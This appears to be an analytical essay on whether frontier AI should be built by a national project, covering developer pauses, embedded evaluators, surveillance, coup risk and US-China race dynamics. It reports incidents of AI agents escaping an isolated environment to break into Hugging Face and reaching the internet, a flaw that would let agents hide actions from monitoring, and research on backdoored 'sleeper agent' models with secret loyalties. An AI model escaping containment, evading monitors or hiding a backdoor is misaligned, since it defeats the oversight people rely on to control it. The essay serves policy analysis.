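In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not trace it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Government ownership alone would not have prevented this. A national project using the same people, models and test environment could have had the same accident, and might have been able to keep it secret for longer.

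The intrusion led to the first of several pauses.

| Developer | When in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | The intrusion, and signs that its Astra model might be exceptionally good at hacking |
| OpenAI | September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
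| OpenAI | Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in mid-November | It needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic | November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety. This did not prevent the September incident, in which a model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws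 and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These measures resemble several of Hastings-Woodhouse's features. But OpenAI stopped training only after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when it was safe to restart. It expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

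Anthropic's delay is better evidence of self-restraint because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and postponed the start of training from November to January. It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

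Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, a wider gap than Epoch AI's figures suggest. By Amodei's estimates, a six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of the lead over China, but it could erase much of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors don't mind a delay, and they might react very differently to one of six months.

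Anthropic paused nine months after it had removed its promise to do so. Written pledges seem to be a poor guide to what a company will do, since it may break a pledge or act without one. The pauses show that companies can accept delays of several weeks despite competition. No leading developer has yet given up a lead over a serious competitor for the sake of safety, which Anthropic's old pledge might have required.

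### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access to its internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and they have company laptops and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

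Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Only METR has the highest level, and groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

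Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because banks get whole teams of experienced examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the company's documents. His firm sells security services, but the objection is reasonable. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings.

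Even so, outsiders find weaknesses that companies miss. METR and the research group Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

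Amodei now wants a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine frontier models, and regulators could block their release, internal use or even training. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company worried about competition should push harder for regulation, and Amodei's proposal largely does what they asked. Unlike voluntary evaluation, it would also give an outsider the power to stop the work. Amodei still opposes halting AI development altogether, because he thinks it would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

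### Would the government be more careful?

In 2026, the American government's treatment of AI models depended on who would use them. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military uses of Claude, while other officials restricted public access to Fable 5 even though Anthropic considered that access safe. Both decisions make sense for a government that wants to have powerful AI and keep it from its enemies. In a national project, the government would be both the main customer and the safety inspector, and no developer could refuse it as Anthropic did.

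Officials have also mostly reacted to accidents. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the White House told AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' websites, including government ones. The instruction may help, but it left the work to the companies.

Earlier projects show that a government can be reckless without commercial competition. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere, and that its scientists had overestimated Germany's progress. Joseph Rotblat left late in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but the project continued. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium site released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area as a secret military experiment, and the public didn't learn of it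 until 1986. Also in 1986, managers at NASA and its contractor launched the space shuttle Challenger even though the contractor's engineers had advised against it, and all seven astronauts died.

The US Navy has a much better record, having operated nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. It relies on private companies to build much of the equipment, but a single office controls design, operation and training. The office's director serves for eight years, which gives some protection from changes of government. This suggests that state control can be very safe if the people responsible for safety have real authority and can keep their jobs after delivering bad news. But reactor designers understood the main dangers well, whereas AI developers still disagree about what to test for.

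### Safety practice in China

Chinese law gives officials a stronger power to stop a public release, but they use it mainly to control what content reaches the public through a model. In November 2025, the tests that a developer must pass before registration became a national standard. Most of them concern political, discriminatory or otherwise banned content, so a model could do well on them and still be good at hacking or designing viruses.

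The government has begun to address those dangers too. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is guidance and isn't legally binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but doesn't specify any tests for frontier models.

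Chinese companies have mostly made general promises. Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but didn't publish the detailed framework it had promised by February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted a safety framework after Anthropic did, but no Chinese company is known to have adopted one.

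The most detailed Chinese framework came from a public institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should never cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory has no power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow its framework.

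DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better with an added filter. The same month, the American government's testing centre reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, so its result deserves some caution, but the two findings are compatible because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's filter.

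An index by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, suggests that the company matters more than the country. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety practices. Meta and xAI got a D, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. The index rewards companies for publishing documents, which favours those used to Western expectations. All these results concern models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

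## Who would hold power over the result?

Good safety practice can prevent accidents, but it does not settle who may use a working model, or against whom. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already argued about one such use, mass surveillance of a country's own people. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser, recounts that a June 2024 contract included Anthropic's limits on surveillance. The Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract a year later, but a new official, Emil Michael, then decided they were too strict. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

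### Who could stop a surveillance system?

Suppose a president wants to use a frontier model to combine Americans' phone locations, purchases and online posts, and to list the people most likely to organise protests. Surveillance on this scale used to take an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch some 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. A model could do most of the reading and sorting, so the president would need far fewer people to cooperate.

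Some of this might be legal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers. The National Security Agency (NSA) has acknowledged buying some Americans' internet records without a warrant. A contract that allows "any lawful purpose" could therefore allow a lot of surveillance without a warrant.

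The table shows who could block the president's system under three American arrangements, and who could block a similar one in China.

| | Private company | Joint project with allies | US government project | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Board** | Can refuse the work, unless a controlling shareholder overrules it | Can refuse if the treaty requires a vote on deployment | Only if Congress gives it that power and protects its members | Can object in private, at some risk |
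| **Investors** | Can replace directors if they have enough votes | Depends on their voting rights | None | Few have enough votes |
| **Staff** | Can refuse, resign and speak out | Can refuse or resign, but secrecy rules limit what they say | Can resign or go to an inspector; leaking secrets is a crime | Can resign; public protest is dangerous |
| **Courts** | Can rule on the surveillance and protect a company that refuses | Can rule on the surveillance | Can rule on it if someone can prove they were a target | Answer to the Party |
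| **Legislature** | Can ban it or refuse the money | Congress and allied parliaments can refuse the money | Can ban it or refuse the money, if members know | Follows the Party leadership |
| **Agencies** | Can object, but the president can replace most of their heads | The same, though allied agencies are independent of him | The same as for a private company | Can argue with one another until the leadership decides |

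Under the joint project, foreign governments could protect Americans from their own president, because Forethought's proposed treaty would require two-thirds of the founding countries to support deployment. But some of those countries are allies that already share intelligence with the United States, and they might not object.

The courts and Congress have strong formal powers, but they can't use them on a system they don't know about. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about several secret programmes. In 2015 an appeals court held that one of them, the bulk collection of phone records, was unlawful, and Congress ended the programme, which had run for more than a decade.

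China has already built a mass surveillance system with older technology. Human Rights Watch has documented that police in Xinjiang, in the west of the country, use a platform that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for investigation. If senior officials supported such a programme, only the Party leadership could stop it, and no leading AI company is known to have publicly refused to help with one.

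### Could a single project help a leader seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, takes the point about willing helpers much further. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and sometimes they don't. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The paper argues that very capable AI could remove this protection in three ways:

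- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone who controls training could give models a secret loyalty. The models would behave normally in tests, so the army would adopt them, and they would turn on the government later.
- A few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to hack, persuade, plan strategy or design weapons that nobody else could match.

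A single government project would make exclusive access much easier, because no other American developer would have a comparable model. Its leaders could also use secrecy laws to hide what they were doing. In the surveillance example, the president could order people who already worked for him to do it instead of having to persuade a company. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis, and that a national project might not stay under democratic control.

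However, the coup paper warns about companies as much as governments. A chief executive could be better placed than a president to insert a secret loyalty into a model, because the chief executive's own staff train it. A private company that absorbed all its competitors would also have exclusive access. The argument therefore counts strongly against a single project but much less against public ownership, and a government could own one of several competing laboratories without creating the same danger.

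The paper's worst scenarios also require AI far more capable than today's, and in some cases robots that can fight. Before then, a leader could use AI to watch opponents, flood a campaign with propaganda and replace uncooperative civil servants. These are common ways for an elected leader to weaken a democracy from within.

### Could a company outweigh an elected government?

New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026) quotes the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who called the Fable 5 dispute the start of a new kind of conflict. Many people on the left worry most about the companies winning it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public can't leave in the hands of oligarchs. He notes that Anthropic wants regulators to block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,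 and describes this as permission to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because setting a threshold for banning a product doesn't permit harm below it. But he has a point that companies are helping to write the rules that would restrain them.

To reverse the surveillance example, suppose the controlling shareholder of an AI company wants to use what people tell its chatbot to identify journalists and politicians who threaten the business. At Meta or xAI, nobody inside the company could overrule him. According to an article from Fudan University, Amodei argues that AI companies should have more separation of power than private firms usually do, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. The trust could replace directors who approved such a scheme, but it might not learn of it in time.

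Regulators could punish the shareholder's scheme, but perhaps not enough. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook a record $5 billion for breaking earlier promises about privacy, but the fine was less than a month of the company's revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg kept control. Congress could pass a stronger law, though the industry spends heavily on elections. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

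Governments can also come to depend on one company. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He feared the attack would escalate the war, and he may have been right, but a private citizen had effectively vetoed an elected government's military operation. A company with a far better AI model than any competitor could have the same power over much of what a government does.

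So far, though, the American government has won most direct confrontations with AI companies. Officials took Fable 5 offline within hours. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball compares this to a country with no drug regulator banning a medicine after a few patients end up in hospital. He thinks the government went from far too lax to far too strict within weeks. Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst, complained that unqualified officials were banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency". Companies seem much more likely to gain power slowly, by shaping laws and making themselves hard to replace, than by defying a president.

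"A simple model of AI governance", a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), suggests a compromise. Its author trusts companies more than any administration, but expects the government to "lunge and take over the whole thing" if it has no say, and so would give officials permanent ways to interfere that improve safety and provide some control, or at least the feeling of it. The prediction fits the Fable 5 dispute fairly well, since officials acted after they had lost trust in Anthropic. But giving officials only the feeling of control would not stop a company from spying on its critics.

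### Bostrom's double veto

Bostrom's plan for open global investment would divide power between the AI company and its host government. In a national project, a use of AI can go ahead if the government wants it. Under his plan, both the company and the government would have to agree, which he calls a dual veto. A surveillance system, for example, would require both a company willing to supply it and the government's permission.

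The value of the company's veto depends on how many companies there are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government would approve a harmful system, and a 30% chance that any given company would agree to build it. If these decisions are independent, the chance of the system going ahead is:

- **With no company veto:** 30%
- **With one company:** 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%
- **With five companies, any of which could build it:** 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 25%

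With five companies, the government needs only one to be willing, so the company veto achieves very little. Bostrom recognises that competitors may do what one company refuses to do, and says this would be a reason to have only one or very few leading companies. But such a company would have exclusive access to the best models, so the coup paper's argument applies to it too, and no number of companies solves both problems.

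The calculation also assumes that the two sides decide independently, but they may collude. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several large phone companies reportedly helped the NSA monitor calls or collect records without warrants. Another, Qwest, reportedly refused, and the surveillance went ahead without it. In 2008 Congress protected the cooperating companies from lawsuits. An AI company would have even more reason to cooperate, because the government can influence its exports, contracts and electricity supply. If a company always agreed with the government, the risk in the example would go back up to 30%.

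Bostrom's plan could make collusion easier. He thinks ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company. These officials might notice a dangerous model sooner, but they might also become too friendly with the people they supervise. He hopes a private company would be more open to public scrutiny than a project run by the security services. The company's foreign shareholders would provide less protection, since they might not care much about surveillance of Americans.

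A company's veto also means little if the government can punish the company for using it. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the Pentagon did this when Anthropic refused to change its product. Companies that publish their weights, as many Chinese companies do, have no veto.

### Can researchers refuse?

Staff can obstruct a deal between their company and the government if they know about it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

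Refusal works best when a developer can't replace the people who refuse, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Public ownership might weaken this pressure. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at a nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. This would save money, but those who left might include the people most willing to object, since they could easily find work elsewhere.

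Automated research would weaken staff much more. A leader who needs 500 researchers has a serious problem if 100 of them refuse to work on surveillance. Once AI does most of the research and 20 people can supervise it, the leader only has to find 20 who will obey. Researchers who want legal protection for whistleblowers, or a formal say in how their models are used, should therefore ask for it while their employers still need them.

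AI models could themselves refuse some requests that violate civil liberties. Reason argues for training them to do so because the public can't rely on governments to restrain themselves. It compares this to encryption, which protects people's messages whatever the government's policy. The comparison is too optimistic, because whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, whereas an official can't remove good encryption without the key. Built-in limits would therefore need some way to stop leaders from quietly changing them.

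### Safeguards against a project's own leaders

The coup paper recommends rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties, and access to the best models for more than one group. The table combines these ideas with others that could apply to a public or joint project.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness | Counterpart in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional oversight | Committees with expert staff get regular reports and can cut off the money | The president's party may control Congress | A legislature that the Party leads |
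| Split control of weights | Several people or countries must approve before anyone can use or change a model | It fails if someone gets a complete copy | None known |
| Audited instructions | Outsiders check whom a model obeys and what it refuses | They may miss a hidden loyalty | Official tests, mainly of political and other banned content |
| Several suppliers | The government buys from competing developers, whose models can check one another | A leader can look for the most obedient supplier | Several developers, all under the same Party |

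Congressional oversight has to be in place before a project starts, because members of Congress can't ask about a project they have never heard of. A law could require reports on every new use of a model inside the United States, and cut off funding automatically if the reports stopped. Independent watchdogs could help, but in January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, leaving it with too few members to do much of its work.

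How well split control works depends on who holds the keys. American nuclear missile crews need two officers to launch, which protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch alone. A project that divided its weights among officials whom the president could dismiss would have the same flaw. Giving keys to Congress, a court or allied governments would be a stronger check, but would also slow the project down in an emergency.

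Audits are promising, but there is good evidence that hidden loyalties would be hard to find and remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors of a national project would therefore need access to its models' weights and training data, which the project's leaders would have strong reasons to refuse.

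China has some of these safeguards in form, but they mostly protect the Party's power. Pre-registration tests help keep a model's answers within the Party's limits, whereas an audit against coups would check whether the model was too loyal to the country's leaders. Chinese courts can also restrain companies. In 2020 a Hangzhou court ordered a wildlife park to delete a customer's facial data, but it is very hard to imagine the same court ordering the security services to do so.

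The legislature is an even weaker check on the leadership. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to two to remove the limit on presidential terms, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely. Competition between companies and ministries probably slows some decisions, and senior officials may disagree in private. But no company, ministry or official has the formal power to stop Xi from using a model as he wishes.

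## Would a national project in one country provoke one in the other?

An openly declared American project to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would probably provoke a strong Chinese response, though not necessarily a national project. Chinese officials already react to what American companies build, and discussed limiting overseas access to Chinese models partly because Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed them. A Chinese project would be even more likely to provoke an American one. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024 with little public evidence that China had one, so proof of one would make the idea much more popular in Washington.

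### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They start from two assumptions that a supporter of the race needs:

1. The first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the AI must be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
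2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman ask what would happen if both assumptions were true, without claiming that either is. The first outcome they describe is war. If China learned that an American project was a year from success, a limited attack on American data centres could look less risky than waiting, because China's nuclear weapons might soon stop protecting it.

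The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But if China didn't understand, the United States would have no reason to race. The project's data centres would be very hard to hide. And China would expect to win only if the race were close, which would leave no time for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. The United States gains little from building a model that Chinese spies can steal, but China has a stronger reason to attack if they can't steal it.

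The project might also lose control of its own AI. A sudden jump in its abilities would give engineers little time to replace safety methods that had worked only on weaker models. An AI able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too.

Even if the project avoided both disasters, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and the United States might lose its democracy while beating an authoritarian rival. A race would increase this risk, because those in charge would have to work quickly and in secret.

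This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but many officials probably expect something in between, such as a large but not decisive advantage in hacking and intelligence gathering. In that case an American project would frighten China less, and the United States would still have good reasons to compete. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

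### When would each government prefer restraint?

Katzke and Futerman compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player would rather cooperate but doesn't want to be the only one who does. Higher numbers in the table are better. (Their own table matches their text only if it lists the column player's number first, so the version here follows the text.)

| | China holds back | China races |
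|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too (a payoff of 10 instead of 2). If China races, the United States does better by racing (1 instead of 0). The best choice for the United States therefore depends on what it expects China to do.

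Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even fairly poor verification would be enough to justify restraint.

But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, Washington would need to be more than 50% confident in Chinese restraint before holding back. If it were more than 10, Washington would race whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the winner to keep control and avoid war will therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

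In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if verification brought the 20% below 10%, which would take more than 90% confidence in Chinese restraint instead of 11%. However, this example leaves out the danger of war. If racing also carried an independent 15% chance of a disastrous war, the total risk of racing would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and the United States would hold back without any better verification.

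Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. A more immediate problem is that satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. A separate national project would be easier to identify than the same work inside a company like Google, so a treaty might have to require much closer monitoring of private developers than of national ones.

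*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Such models are useful for finding the assumption that people disagree about, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a war or a loss of control is.

### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) agrees that a national race would be extremely dangerous, but doesn't expect a treaty alone to prevent it. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would ban. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project, because China could easily spot it by satellite and would respond before it succeeded.

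They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that might bring world dominance or escape human control. The threats would rise in steps:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs badly.
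3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation, since data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long. To keep the threats from causing a war by accident, they want countries to make the steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. An AI inspector might report whether a site was training a forbidden model without revealing anything else about it.

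The main difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a company may use the same chips for a chatbot one week and for automated research the next. China might attack too early or too late, and American officials wouldn't know which step would provoke an attack.

Secret attacks can't deter anyone if nobody notices them, yet Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that sabotage can pass for an ordinary software fault. A real fault could also look like sabotage. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to trace it to its own agents, even though it had its own records to examine. A government that suspected an enemy might act before it had traced the cause.

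If developers learned to resist hacking, the situation could become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be very unstable. It is also hard to believe that China would bomb a data centre in Texas over a training run it didn't fully understand.

The historical evidence for deterrence by sabotage is mixed. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran continued enriching uranium. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat of sabotage may well make a government more cautious, but to work reliably it would need much the same inspections as a treaty.

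### Would China race anyway?

Many supporters of a race think American restraint would give China the lead. Trump took this view in September 2026, when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because China wanted to stop American progress. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more. Epoch AI's figures suggest a lead of only four to seven months, which would strengthen his case because even a short pause could erase it.

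Some statements by Chinese leaders support this fear, such as Xi Jinping's call for a "whole-nation" effort in AI. But Xi has also warned about AI's risks. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Cairo Review says that Chinese writing on military AI treats superintelligence as a long-term risk, behind nearer ones such as autonomous weapons. Such statements are easy to make, though, and a country that is behind gains more than the one ahead if everyone slows down.

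Beijing's spending is better evidence of its aims. The national AI fund has about $9 billion in capital, less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in five days of 2026. That figure leaves out local funds and subsidies, but it is very little for a government said to want superintelligence before anyone else. The AI Plus programme is mostly meant to get factories, schools and offices to use AI.

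China's chip purchases also suggest that it is not rushing to build superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government trying to build superintelligence within two or three years would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing could be favouring Chinese chips to prepare for a longer race, but that still leaves more time for negotiation than a rush would.

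China is probably not racing to superintelligence currently. There is much less evidence about what it would do if the United States stopped. China decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955, after the United States hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, which suggests that its weapons projects respond to American behaviour. But in 1963 it refused to join a treaty limiting nuclear tests, because the treaty would have stopped it before it caught up. China might reject an AI treaty for the same reason if the treaty froze it half a year behind.

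### How each side misreads the other

A government could provoke a race without starting a national project. The Cairo Review argues that each side interprets the other's partial controls as militarisation. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that the US government won't let a private company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts conclude from Chinese licences, plans and Party channels that the Chinese government has effectively nationalised its laboratories.

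Both interpretations are partly right, which makes them hard to correct. Anthropic's engineers were helping with cyber operations against China while the company was suing the Pentagon. Beijing can direct DeepSeek, but there is no public evidence that it decides what DeepSeek trains.

The essay puts some of the blame on company leaders. Dario Amodei has argued both that advanced AI needs strict safety rules and that democracies must stay ahead of China. To Chinese officials, a safety rule that also denies China chips may look like containment. Comparisons with nuclear weapons make this worse, because a government that takes them literally will expect a weapons programme. Jensen Huang objected to the comparison, saying that he recommends Nvidia's chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". As the head of Nvidia, he had an obvious reason to dislike it.

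These fears could reinforce each other. If Washington moved frontier developers into classified buildings to protect their model weights, Chinese officials would see secrecy, military guards and fewer published papers, and might respond by bringing their own developers under closer control. American officials could then cite that response as proof that the secrecy was necessary. A race could start this way even if neither side wanted one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

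### What has the US-China dialogue produced?

The two governments have at least started talking about AI. Their officials met once on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a separate channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

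According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing still says "artificial intelligence", though its foreign ministry said it respects the American wording.

The incident channel could be the most useful part. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents count, or what should happen after a warning. The channel also can't help until the sender knows what has happened, and in July OpenAI took a week to find out.

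Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing before release and human control over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the talks, and it is unclear whether they held a session separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

That meeting produced the most specific commitment so far. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Both governments did publish a narrower promise that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear what "major" means in the new promise. A commander could reasonably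 think it allows a drone to choose its own targets in a small battle.

None of this limits what either country may train or lets either inspect the other's data centres, so it does little to raise the confidence that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. Competition continued during the talks. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
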